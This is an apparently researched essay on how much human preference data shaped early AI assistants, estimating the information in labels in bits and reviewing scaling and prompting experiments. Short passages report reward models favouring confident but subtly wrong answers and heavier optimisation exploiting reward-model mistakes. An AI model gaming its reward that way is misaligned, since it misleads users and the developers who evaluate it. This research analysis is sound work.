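HelpSteer2's 10,000 items were enough to train a reward model that scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. This was the highest score at the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84.7%. NVIDIA then used the reward model to filter and rank answers from other models, so a small number of human judgments influenced much more training data.

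According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, the finished assistant did better than Llama 3 70B at following instructions and at chat. Meta had listed over 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama 3, about 500 times as many as NVIDIA used. The comparison shows that a company could make a competitive assistant in 2024 without millions of new human annotations. It isn't a controlled test of what human data adds, because NVIDIA's model is almost five times as large and the two companies may have counted examples differently.

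The figure of 20,000 also excludes some human influence. Many of the prompts came from Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a model that the company Mistral had already trained as an assistant, and others came from real people's conversations with chatbots. NVIDIA had included a small number of question-and-answer examples in the last stage of pretraining, so its base model was trained on assistant-like text before NVIDIA used the 20,000 items.

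### How Skywork stretched a small human-checked core

Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI, relied on a more elaborate mixture of human and model labeling. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million public preference pairs, over 99% of which contained prompts or answers from models. They processed them in six steps:

1. Models described each pair in an initial pool, including the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer would need.
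2. People checked a small part of the pool. They could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves.
3. A reward model learned from pairs that models had labeled, and Liu and colleagues tested it on the pairs that people had checked.
4. Where the reward model was wrong or unsure, a search found up to eight similar unchecked pairs.
5. Several language models labeled those pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples. Steps 3 to 5 ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs.
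6. For the tens of millions of pairs that remained, Liu and colleagues trained a second reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the first reward model or the language models.

About 26 million pairs remained in the final dataset. Liu and colleagues say people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, but the number may have been closer to 100,000. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or 78,000 to 117,000 in total. If this estimate is right, people fully checked less than half a percent of the dataset.

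Those checks greatly improved the results. In a test on an early version of the data, a reward model trained with the help of human-checked pairs averaged 83.0 on a set of benchmarks after eight rounds. When models did all the labeling and filtering without human guidance, the average was 74.5, not far above the 72.2 from uncurated data. This is a better test than Nemotron-4 of whether human labels still help, because both versions started with the same pool of pairs.

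But much of the benefit came from the information and tools annotators had. In a separate experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, as most of InstructGPT's and Anthropic's labelers presumably did, improved the reward model by just 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw the models' descriptions of each pair, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. Models therefore helped produce the "human" labels in Skywork's core.

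The labels are also not quite preferences, because annotators applied written guidelines to each pair instead of following their own taste, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may leave out minority preferences. It probably works best where one answer is better for reasons most people would accept, such as a factual error in the other.

### Where the human judgment went

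Anthropic's experiment is the best evidence from these projects that assistants never needed many human labels, but it covered only harmlessness. The model that judged the answers had not been trained on human preferences, yet it produced useful labels from a page of instructions. If a base model can already identify which of two answers a polite and ethical person would give, people mainly need to specify that they want that answer. However, the assistant that rewrote the harmful answers had been trained on human comparisons, and Anthropic kept all 135,296 of its human labels for helpfulness.

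UltraFeedback is much weaker evidence. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with human feedback, so the model's scores probably reflect the judgments of OpenAI's labelers as well as the standards in Cui and colleagues' prompt. The same applies to Nemotron-4's use of Mixtral and to the assistants that labeled pairs for Skywork. These projects needed fewer new human labels partly because they indirectly reused old ones. Nobody can count the reused labels, because OpenAI has not published how many comparisons it used for GPT-4.

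Human judgment also moved into written instructions. A developer who writes "prefer the less evasive answer" affects every label, while a crowdworker's choice affects only one pair. The harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI still strongly affected the assistant, but they were controlled by a few researchers at Anthropic instead of many crowdworkers.

A small count of human labels therefore leaves out more of the preference judgments behind a 2024 model than behind the first assistants. InstructGPT could take very little from earlier assistants, so its 33,207 rankings are much closer to a full count of those judgments than Nemotron-4's 10,000 are.

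## How much information the labels carried

All the rankings that trained InstructGPT would fit in a file of less than 100 kilobytes, while the weights of its largest version take up 350 gigabytes. The size of that file is an upper limit on the information in the labels. Calculating this limit for each assistant requires only the number of judgments and the number of possible outcomes per judgment. The models received less information than the limit, because labelers often disagreed and some of their choices were easy to predict.

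### The ceiling for each assistant

A judgment with N possible outcomes carries at most log₂ N bits, and it reaches that maximum only if all the outcomes are equally likely. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ranking of four carries at most 4.6 bits. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits. The 33,207 rankings by OpenAI's labelers would therefore carry at most 152,000 bits if the labelers had always ranked four answers, and at most 613,000 bits if they had always ranked nine.

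Counting each pair as one bit gives much larger totals, from 199,000 to 1.2 million, because it counts some of the information more than once. Three answers form three pairs, which would have eight possible patterns if the choices were independent. But two of those patterns are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse), and no ranking can produce them. The other six carry at most 2.6 bits, not 3. Nine answers form 36 pairs, which would have almost 69 billion patterns if the choices were independent, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings. Counting only the eight choices between neighboring answers gives too low a total, because a ranking also records which answers were neighbors.

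Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to declare ties between answers of similar quality. Ties increase the number of possible rankings to 75 for four answers and about 7.1 million for nine, so the strict upper limit on the information in the rankings is between 207,000 and 756,000 bits. The labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, but the reward model's training formula used only the ranked pairs.

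Anthropic's comparisons each had two possible outcomes, so 162,000 of them carry at most 162,000 bits. Meta's annotators chose one of two answers and one of four grades, so each comparison had eight possible outcomes and carries at most 3 bits.

| Assistant | Possible outcomes per judgment | Most bits per judgment | Most bits in total | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, if always four answers | 24 | 4.6 | 152,000 | 19 kilobytes |
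| InstructGPT, if always nine answers | 362,880 | 18.5 | 613,000 | 77 kilobytes |
| InstructGPT, nine answers with ties | 7,087,261 | 22.8 | 756,000 | 94 kilobytes |
| Anthropic's early assistants | 2 | 1 | 162,000 | 20 kilobytes |
| Llama 2-Chat, choices only | 2 | 1 | 1.4 million | 177 kilobytes |
| Llama 2-Chat, choices and grades | 8 | 3 | 4.3 million | 532 kilobytes |

Anthropic had almost five times as many judgments as OpenAI, but the maximum amount of information its labels could carry is about the same or lower. The maximum for Llama 2-Chat is higher, though its labels would still fit on a floppy disk.

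### How often judges agreed

A label is informative only to the extent that it depends on which answer is better. Suppose each of the two answers is equally likely to be the better one, and a labeler picks the better one with probability q. The label then carries 1 − H(q) bits about which answer is better, where H(q) is the entropy, in bits, of a choice between two options with probabilities q and 1 − q.

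Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. What this implies depends on whose judgment counts as correct. If the researchers were always right, q is 0.63 and a label carries 0.05 bits, so all 162,000 labels carry about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. But the researchers may have been as fallible as the crowdworkers. If both groups made mistakes equally often and independently, they agreed whenever both were right or both were wrong, so

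q² + (1 − q)² = 0.63.

This gives a q of about 0.755, so each label carries about 0.20 bits and the total is about 32,000 bits. The second assumption is probably more accurate, since the researchers had no special knowledge of which answers users would find helpful.

The 63% figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone could move it by five percentage points and put the lower estimate anywhere from 3,000 to 16,000 bits. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was poor, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

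OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they were equally likely to make mistakes, each was right about 84% of the time, and one comparison carries about 0.36 bits. Applying the same discount to whole rankings leaves between 54,000 and 219,000 bits. This correction is rough, because a labeler who misplaces an answer probably confuses it with one of similar quality. OpenAI had selected these labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers, which could have raised the agreement rate, but a second group that it hired without a screening test agreed more often, 77.3% of the time.

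### Why average accuracy understates the information

These estimates assume that every comparison was equally hard. Suppose instead that 26% of Anthropic's comparisons were so clear that researchers and crowdworkers always agreed, and that the labels on the rest were random. They would still agree 63% of the time (26% plus half of 74%). But each clear label would carry a full bit, so the average would be 0.26 bits, five times the lowest estimate, and the total would be about 42,000 bits.

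Meta's data was a mixture of this kind. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch and tested how often its reward models predicted the annotator's choice. The table below shows the results by grade, with the number of bits each accuracy would imply.

| Annotator's grade for the chosen answer | Helpfulness accuracy | Bits | Safety accuracy | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 0.29 | 94.3% | 0.68 |
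| Better | 67.5% | 0.09 | 76.3% | 0.21 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.03 | 65.7% | 0.07 |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 0.006 | 55.3% | 0.008 |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 0.05 | 64.5% | 0.06 |

By this measure, one "significantly better" safety label carries as much information as more than 80 labels in the lowest grade. If the test set had contained equal numbers of the four grades, the average safety accuracy would have been about 73%. The actual average was 64.5%, which means that most of the test set was close calls.

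Applied to all 1.4 million comparisons, the averages imply only 72,000 to 87,000 bits. That is too low, partly because it ignores the mixture of grades. Some of the wrong predictions were also the reward model's mistakes rather than the annotators', so the labels were at least as reliable as the model was accurate. Accuracy also ignores confidence. A reward model that is right 63% of the time overall may give some pairs scores that indicate near certainty. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons had very well calibrated scores, meaning that people chose an answer about as often as the scores predicted.

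InstructGPT's reward model predicted 72.4% of the choices of the labelers who had supplied its training data. When OpenAI left a fifth of the labelers out of the training data and tested the reward model on them, it predicted 69.6%. Two labelers agreed about as often, so the reward model predicted a labeler's choice roughly as well as another labeler would have. The small drop suggests that it had learned mostly preferences that the labelers shared.

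Reliable labels can still add little to what a model has already learned. Meta used GPT-4 to pick the better answer in its test comparisons, without training it on any of Meta's labels, and GPT-4 was right 58.6% of the time for helpfulness and 58.1% for safety. GPT-4 therefore achieved more than half of the reward models' advantage over chance without Meta's labels, although it had been through its own RLHF. The most valuable labels record preferences that are clear to people but that the model would not have predicted. None of the developers reported how many of these labels they had.

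### What agreement rates miss

Labelers sometimes disagree because their tastes differ. If one likes short answers and another likes long ones, both may label perfectly by their own standards and still disagree half the time. Their labels carry a lot of information about each labeler's preferences but little about any preference they share. A single reward model can use only the shared part unless it also receives the labeler's identity as input.

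Labelers also disagree because they rush. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference takes effort to find. Two summaries of a long report may look equally good to someone who has skimmed it, even if one contains a serious error. The label is then uninformative, although with more time the labeler could have supplied a full bit. In the Skywork experiment, annotators with search engines and AI assistants made much more useful labels, which supports this explanation.

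Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. Anthropic didn't expect its crowdworkers to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. If a fake link impresses both judges, the calculation counts their label as reliable. Collecting more labels of the same kind would reinforce the mistake.

### Compared with the model, its pretraining and the possible prompts

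Not all of the 350 gigabytes of weights can be used to store information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the usable part by training hundreds of models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and so can only be memorized. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with the same kind of design as GPT-3 and up to 1.5 billion parameters.

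The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the model and the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test on another family of models and got about 0.8. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2, which Allen-Zhu and Li derived from invented facts. The differences don't matter much here, because even at 0.8 bits per parameter, InstructGPT would need only about 770,000 of its 175 billion parameters to store 613,000 bits of rankings.

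The reward model had 6 billion parameters and could have memorized every ranking thousands of times over, so its capacity can't have limited what it learned from the labels. This excess capacity helps explain why the model overfitted so quickly when OpenAI treated all the pairs as independent.

Pretraining provided far more information than the labels did. GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens, and each token provided information to the extent that the model hadn't predicted it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts this at up to 16 bits per token at the start of training, when the model can't yet predict which of some 50,000 tokens comes next, and about 3 bits for most of pretraining. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) gives about 1 bit per token as typical of language model datasets. At 1 to 3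 bits per token, GPT-3's pretraining text carried 300 to 900 billion bits, about half a million to six million times the most that InstructGPT's rankings could have carried. At the same rates, a ranking of nine answers carries at most as much information as 6 to 18 tokens of ordinary text, or about a sentence.

The rankings also covered very few of the requests people might make. The median prompt in OpenAI's ranked set was 64 tokens long. If each token carries 1 bit, there are about 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion, plausible prompts of that length, and OpenAI's labelers saw fewer than one in 500 trillion of them. Deciding separately whether to refuse each of these prompts would take 18 billion billion bits, one per prompt. The rankings carried enough information for at most about 613,000 such decisions. On all other prompts, the assistant's behavior had to follow from some general pattern, and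 the labels could only influence which pattern it learned.

### Demonstrations probably carried more bits

OpenAI's training demonstrations contained about 555,000 tokens of answers, going by the average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report. Assuming 1 to 3 bits per token, the answers carried between 555,000 and 1.7 million bits. The rankings carried at most 152,000 to 613,000 bits, so the demonstrations probably carried more information, possibly several times as much.

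The estimate for demonstrations is probably too high, because OpenAI built many of them from shared instructions, with other examples of the same task in the prompt. If the task was to label tweets "Positive" or "Negative", a model could easily predict the next answer after reading several examples. A quarter of the contractors' answers were nine tokens or shorter, so many of them may have carried only a few bits each.

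If Meta's 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2-Chat averaged 234 tokens, like the answers in its comparisons, they contained 6.4 million tokens. At 1 to 3 bits per token, that would be 6 to 19 million bits, more than the 4.3 million bits in the comparisons, even with their grades counted. Anthropic's early assistants had no human demonstrations, so comparisons were their main source of new human information about how to behave.

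Much of the information in a demonstration is irrelevant to what makes an answer good. OpenAI's labeler used the names Margaret and Tom in the example sentence for "serendipity". They were hard to predict, so they carried many bits, but other names would have worked as well. Imitation trains the model to produce these names just as it trains the model to write one short sentence, which may have been the useful part of the example. In comparisons, by contrast, accidental details such as names tend to appear equally often in winning and losing answers, so their effect mostly averages out over many comparisons.

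### What the ceiling proves

A theorem called the data-processing inequality turns these counts into a limit on the finished model. The theorem is about mutual information, the number of bits one thing reveals about another. If A affects C only through B, then C can't reveal more about A than B does. For example, a photocopy of a letter can't reveal more about the letter's author than the original does.

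Here the first thing is the labelers' preferences, the second is the labels and the third is the finished assistant. With the base model, prompts, sampled answers and demonstrations held fixed, the inequality says

I(preferences; assistant) ≤ I(preferences; labels) ≤ H(labels),

where I is mutual information and H(labels) is at most the ceiling in the table. Training a larger reward model or running reinforcement learning for longer can't raise this limit. It also holds when developers collect labels in rounds, as Anthropic and Meta did. The answers in a later round depend on earlier labels, but each round can add only as many bits as its own labels carry.

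The limit leaves out information that reached the model by other routes, such as the demonstrations, the choice of prompts, and developers' choices between versions of the model. Ouyang and colleagues tried five learning rates for one stage of training their largest model and picked among the results by score. Choosing one of five options takes only 2.3 bits, but the choice could still have affected every answer.

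OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness first. That instruction affected the assistant through the labelers' rankings, so its influence counts as part of the maximum information the labels could carry. The labelers' own preferences therefore contributed less than that maximum, and nobody can tell from the labels alone how much less.

The limit also doesn't measure how much the assistant's behavior could change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a change to a model can be and still have a large effect. They froze all of the roughly 7.6 billion parameters of an assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained 13 new numbers, which a fixed random formula turned into adjustments throughout the network. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, so training could add at most 208 bits of information to the model.

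Reinforcement learning on math problems raised the model's average score on six math tests from 40.3 to 50.1 when only 208 bits were trained, and to 55.2 when all of its parameters were trained. The 208 bits were therefore enough for about two-thirds of the improvement. In a separate experiment on grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Part of that gain may come from how the researchers set up the test, because their other results list the model at 88.2% on the same problems before reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining.

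If 208 bits can change a model's behavior that much, the 8,000 to 42,000 bits that Anthropic's noisy labels may have carried could certainly do so. Researchers have studied the separate question of how many bits a particular behavior requires, which they call task complexity.

### Whether bits are the right measure

AI researchers argued about bits per example long before ChatGPT. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) dates the best-known version of the argument to a 2016 conference, where LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. The bulk of the cake was unsupervised learning, in which a model predicts parts of its data from other parts, as in pretraining. Supervised learning on human labels was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry.

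*A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) gave rough estimates of how much information each type of learning provides. Reinforcement learning provides a few bits for some examples, and supervised learning provides 10 to 10,000 bits per example. Predicting future video frames provides millions, though LeCun warned that these were "unreliable bits". He argued that the amount of information a machine must predict determines how large a machine we can train. This is a good argument for why a model as large as GPT-3 needed pretraining, but it doesn't establish how much reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior after pretraining.

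*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman of Thinking Machines, made the argument more precise. Schulman had also worked on InstructGPT. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model and trains a much smaller set of added parameters. In Schulman's reinforcement learning experiments on math problems, even the smallest standard version of LoRA worked as well as training the whole model.

Schulman had expected this because the rewards carried so little information. In the kind of reinforcement learning the experiments used, each update is the product of a direction and a number. The model's answer determines the direction, and the number is how much better than expected the answer scored. Only the number depends on the reward, so by the data-processing inequality an update can't reveal more about the reward than that number does. If the number has B possible values, the limit is log₂ B bits per answer,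 which is 1 bit for a simple success or failure. One run had about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, so it supplied at most about 320,000 bits, and the smallest version of LoRA had 3 million parameters to store them in.

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 256,000 answers. At 1 bit per answer, that stage would have given the assistant at most 256,000 bits, less than the highest estimate for the rankings. The reinforcement learning could then have limited what the assistant learned more than the labels did. But Thinking Machines notes that the 1-bit figure applies to one family of methods, not to reinforcement learning in general. A reward-model score can take many values, so it can carry more than 1 bit. OpenAI's algorithm also used a second network, initially copied from the reward model, to estimate how well an unfinished answer was going.

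The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a similar argument about reasoning models, which may write tens of thousands of tokens before an answer is marked right or wrong. On tasks that take a million tokens, they gain less than one bit per million tokens, compared with about three bits per token in pretraining. A success-or-failure reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the reward carries 0.08 bits on average, and if it never succeeds, the reward carries none. RLHF provides more information per token. InstructGPT's answers were at most 1,000 tokens long, and the reward model could score even a bad answer as better or worse than another.

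Reinforcement learning works much better than these numbers suggest, and this may be because more of its information is about the behavior developers want. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every word, including the exact wording of a careless forum comment, whereas a reward depends only on whether the model did what the developers wanted. Morris and colleagues make this argument about imitation. A worked solution doesn't show which of its parts led to the right answer, so a model trained to copy it must learn all of them. With a reward and many attempts, features that help appear more often in successful answers, while the effects of other features cancel out. Their results fit this explanation. With 13 trained numbers, imitation raised accuracy on the word problems to 83%, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning.

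A small amount of well-targeted information is enough only if the model is already close to the goal. Nobody could teach a model French from scratch with 200,000 rewards, but that may be plenty to get a model that already knows French to answer questions in it. The Oxford Martin analysis largely agrees, and points out that a high limit on information doesn't guarantee that a model learns more. It suggests that the problem is breadth, because reinforcement learning greatly improves the skills developers choose to train but does less for the thousands they never thought about.

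One side is mostly asking how many choices the bits could settle, and the other is asking how much behavior each choice affects. Their debate is also mainly about math and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Rewards in those tasks have almost no noise and are based on the result the developers want, while human comparisons are noisier and reflect whatever a labeler prefers after a short look. When Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about US elections as a test, the company's reward models strongly preferred a confident explanation with subtle errors to an admission of ignorance. The answers were unlike the model-written text used to train the reward models, which may have contributed, but a labeler who didn't check the facts could easily have made the same choice.

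## Experiments that vary the amount of human data

The bit counts put an upper limit on what the labels could have taught, but they don't show how much worse an assistant would be with fewer labels. To study this, some researchers trained reward models on more and more comparisons. Others used no comparisons and tried to turn a base model into an assistant with a prompt or a small set of demonstrations.

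### What more comparisons added

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 would add a little over 3 points, while making the model eight times as large would add more than 5 without any new labels.

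Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in Anthropic's conversations. They usually trained a reward model in one pass through the data, so its accuracy partway through shows roughly how accurate it would have been with a smaller dataset. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data doubled, although the trend was less regular on some data, including OpenAI's summaries. Meta retrained its reward models as each week's comparisons came in, and their accuracy was still rising when the total reached 1.4 million comparisons.

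A gain of one percentage point in accuracy can matter more than it seems, because many comparisons are too close for any reward model to predict. Some of the remaining errors were systematic. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then tested whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model had apparently learned that people usually prefer longer summaries, but not when a shorter one is better.

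### Fifteen million forum votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of forum answers, more than ten times as many as Meta's annotators had compared. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with more net votes.

Before the main experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested how well it predicted votes on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy was 62.8% with Stack Exchange data, 60.2% with Quora and 55.1% with Reddit. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 62.9%. Much of what people like in a chatbot's answer therefore seems to be general enough to learn from answers about mathematics.

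Wang and colleagues then used Stack Exchange alone for the full 15 million pairs, and found that the benefit of more data depended on what they tested:

- On answers with deliberate flaws, such as a planted factual error or a well-written reply to the wrong question, models of every size kept improving.
- On math, programming and other questions with a correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests. The 7-billion model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none.
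- On subjective preferences, no model kept improving. The tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators and judgments by GPT-4. Performance leveled off after about 3 million pairs, and sometimes declined.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the subjective result. Early in training, their reward model got 82% of pairs right when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second slowly rose, so the model learned to prefer longer answers almost immediately and spent most of its training learning the exceptions. This made it better at judging forum answers but worse at predicting the choices of judges who reward length.

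Style can't be the full explanation, though. When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help. The correction made little difference on the trained annotators' ratings, where more data didn't help either. Perhaps forum voters and other judges share only a few preferences, which are easy to learn, and the rest are specific to each group. If so, a model can't learn the tastes of Chatbot Arena visitors from more Stack Exchange votes, though it might from more of those visitors' own votes.

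The forum votes did reduce the need for other comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, with and without training them on the forum data first. The forum data raised accuracy from 83.1% to 89.8% on one test of flawed answers, and from 69.9% to 77.2% on a math test. The improvements were mostly smaller when the researchers used about 800,000 comparisons instead of 7,000.

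For preference model pretraining, Anthropic had similarly trained its reward models on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on vandalism that Wikipedia's editors had reverted. The total of 162,000 comparisons excludes all of these judgments.

### A formula for diminishing returns

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to better answers. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured the quality of the answers directly. The study used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality of each answer. This model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, a small reward model picked the answer it rated highest from up to 8,192 candidates,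 and the large model scored that answer.

They define the gain as how far the chosen answer's score exceeds the average. With M comparisons, the gain closely followed

gain = a + b × √(ln M),

where ln is the natural logarithm and a and b are constants fitted to the data. This formula rises very slowly. Raising M from 600 to 1,200 should provide 13% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Doubling again at 300,000 should add another 9% of that amount, but would take 300,000 new labels instead of 600, so each new label would be worth about 700 times less. If the formula applied to the early assistants, going from Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons to Meta's 1.4 million would add 29% of the same amount.

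A formula that uses ln M instead of the square root of M, like the trend Bai and colleagues found for accuracy, fits almost as well for the smallest reward model, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%. The square root fits clearly better for the larger models, although the two formulas make similar predictions over this range. Growth in proportion to M fits badly, explaining only 57%.

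Aouad and colleagues derived the formula by treating training as a search for the best answer in a large pool. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random answers is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. The larger pool is a hundred times the size but adds only 1.4 standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which only some fraction p would suit a given prompt. The expected gain therefore can't exceed

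σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality and K is how far training moves the model from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence behind the penalty in RLHF.

The formula means that either too few labels or too little training can limit the result. It also suggests that each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies training harder against the reward model, by about 3.3 more bits of KL divergence. Training beyond that point may produce answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this happen. With enough training, the answers their reward model scored highest were the ones people liked less.

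The derivation assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, except through the fraction p. But a reward model is meant to judge new answers, so the close fit is better evidence for the formula than the derivation is. The fit also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, roughly how often Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers.

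No one knows yet whether the formula holds for human labels. The noise was random, whereas people also make consistent mistakes, such as preferring answers with fake links. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged their datasets by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. The datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000, while InstructGPT's rankings covered 33,207. Some of the improvement with larger datasets may therefore have come from the variety of prompts.

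### A prompt of fourteen conversations

The first few hundred comparisons have a large effect, but an assistant may not need any. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, two researchers at Anthropic wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put this text before each new request to a base model, and the model continued in the same manner. They didn't change the model's parameters or use any preference labels.

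None of the conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behavior anyway. Larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall with model size when the prompt was included. The base models had evidently learned what kind of character talks like the assistant in the prompt, and that such a character would also refuse to do certain things.

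At 1 to 3 bits per token, the prompt carried perhaps 6,000 to 18,000 bits, which overlaps the estimate of 8,000 to 42,000 bits for Anthropic's noisy labels. Either was enough to pick out a kind of assistant that the model could already imitate. Askell and colleagues also tried a prompt with only one conversation. Contractors liked the results less but could still use the model as an assistant.

Training on human labels still improved on prompting alone. Askell and colleagues had written about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic's later reward models, trained on its workers' comparisons, chose the better answer 86% of the time and did much better than the prompted models. Askell and colleagues also expected prompting to have limits. A prompted model imitates what a helpful assistant would plausibly say, so it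 may offer to book a flight even though it can't.

### A thousand demonstrations

Two years later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the idea behind these results the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. If this is true, a small number of examples should be enough for that later training.

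"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" trained Meta's LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 demonstrations, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The demonstrations included 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow and 200 answers that the researchers wrote. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. LIMA's answer was at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

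LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. A comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative, because Zhou and colleagues trained it from the same base model as LIMA, on 52,000 examples written by another model. Crowdworkers still tended to prefer LIMA. In smaller experiments, filtering the examples for quality improved the results by half a point on a six-point scale, and more varied prompts also helped, but adding more examples of the same kind might not help.

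LIMA's dataset had only a thousand examples, but the answers were long. They averaged 685 tokens, for a total of about 685,000, which is more text than all 12,725 of InstructGPT's training demonstrations contained. At 1 to 3 bits per token, LIMA's answers carried at least as much information as the maximum InstructGPT's rankings could have carried.

The demonstrations also reflected human preferences. Zhou and colleagues took the highest-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer to each only if its score was at least 10. They chose short stories from the most upvoted posts on a Reddit forum. Thousands of voters had thus picked out good answers for LIMA to imitate. The experiment shows that developers can train an assistant without a reward model, but it doesn't test whether they can do so without people's judgments about which answers are better.

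LIMA was weakest on safety. Only 13 of its demonstrations involved malicious or toxic requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when that intent was implicit. Since 13 examples can't cover much, most of its safe responses must have come from generalization, which had obvious gaps.

### Which words the training changed

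Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis by comparing assistants with their base models token by token. They had the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and everything the assistant had written so far, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token.

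The base model ranked the assistant's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of base models and assistants, only about 5–8% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were words like "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry", which set a tone, organize an answer or begin a refusal. The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried facts. For example, when asked about the smallest dog breed, both models ranked "Chihuahua" first once the sentence had begun.

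This is good evidence that the facts came from pretraining, but weaker evidence that the training had a small effect on behavior, because the base model was always given the assistant's earlier words. A base model can easily predict a refusal once an answer starts with "I cannot", and the same model will predict instructions if the answer starts with "Sure". The training may have changed only the one token in a hundred that decided whether the user got help. A typical answer in Meta's comparisons had 234 tokens, so at 5–8% there would be about 12 to 19 places where the training could redirect it.

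Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behavior without training. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and as few as three example answers before each request. On a set of 1,000 instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat some assistants trained with supervised fine-tuning or RLHF, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat.

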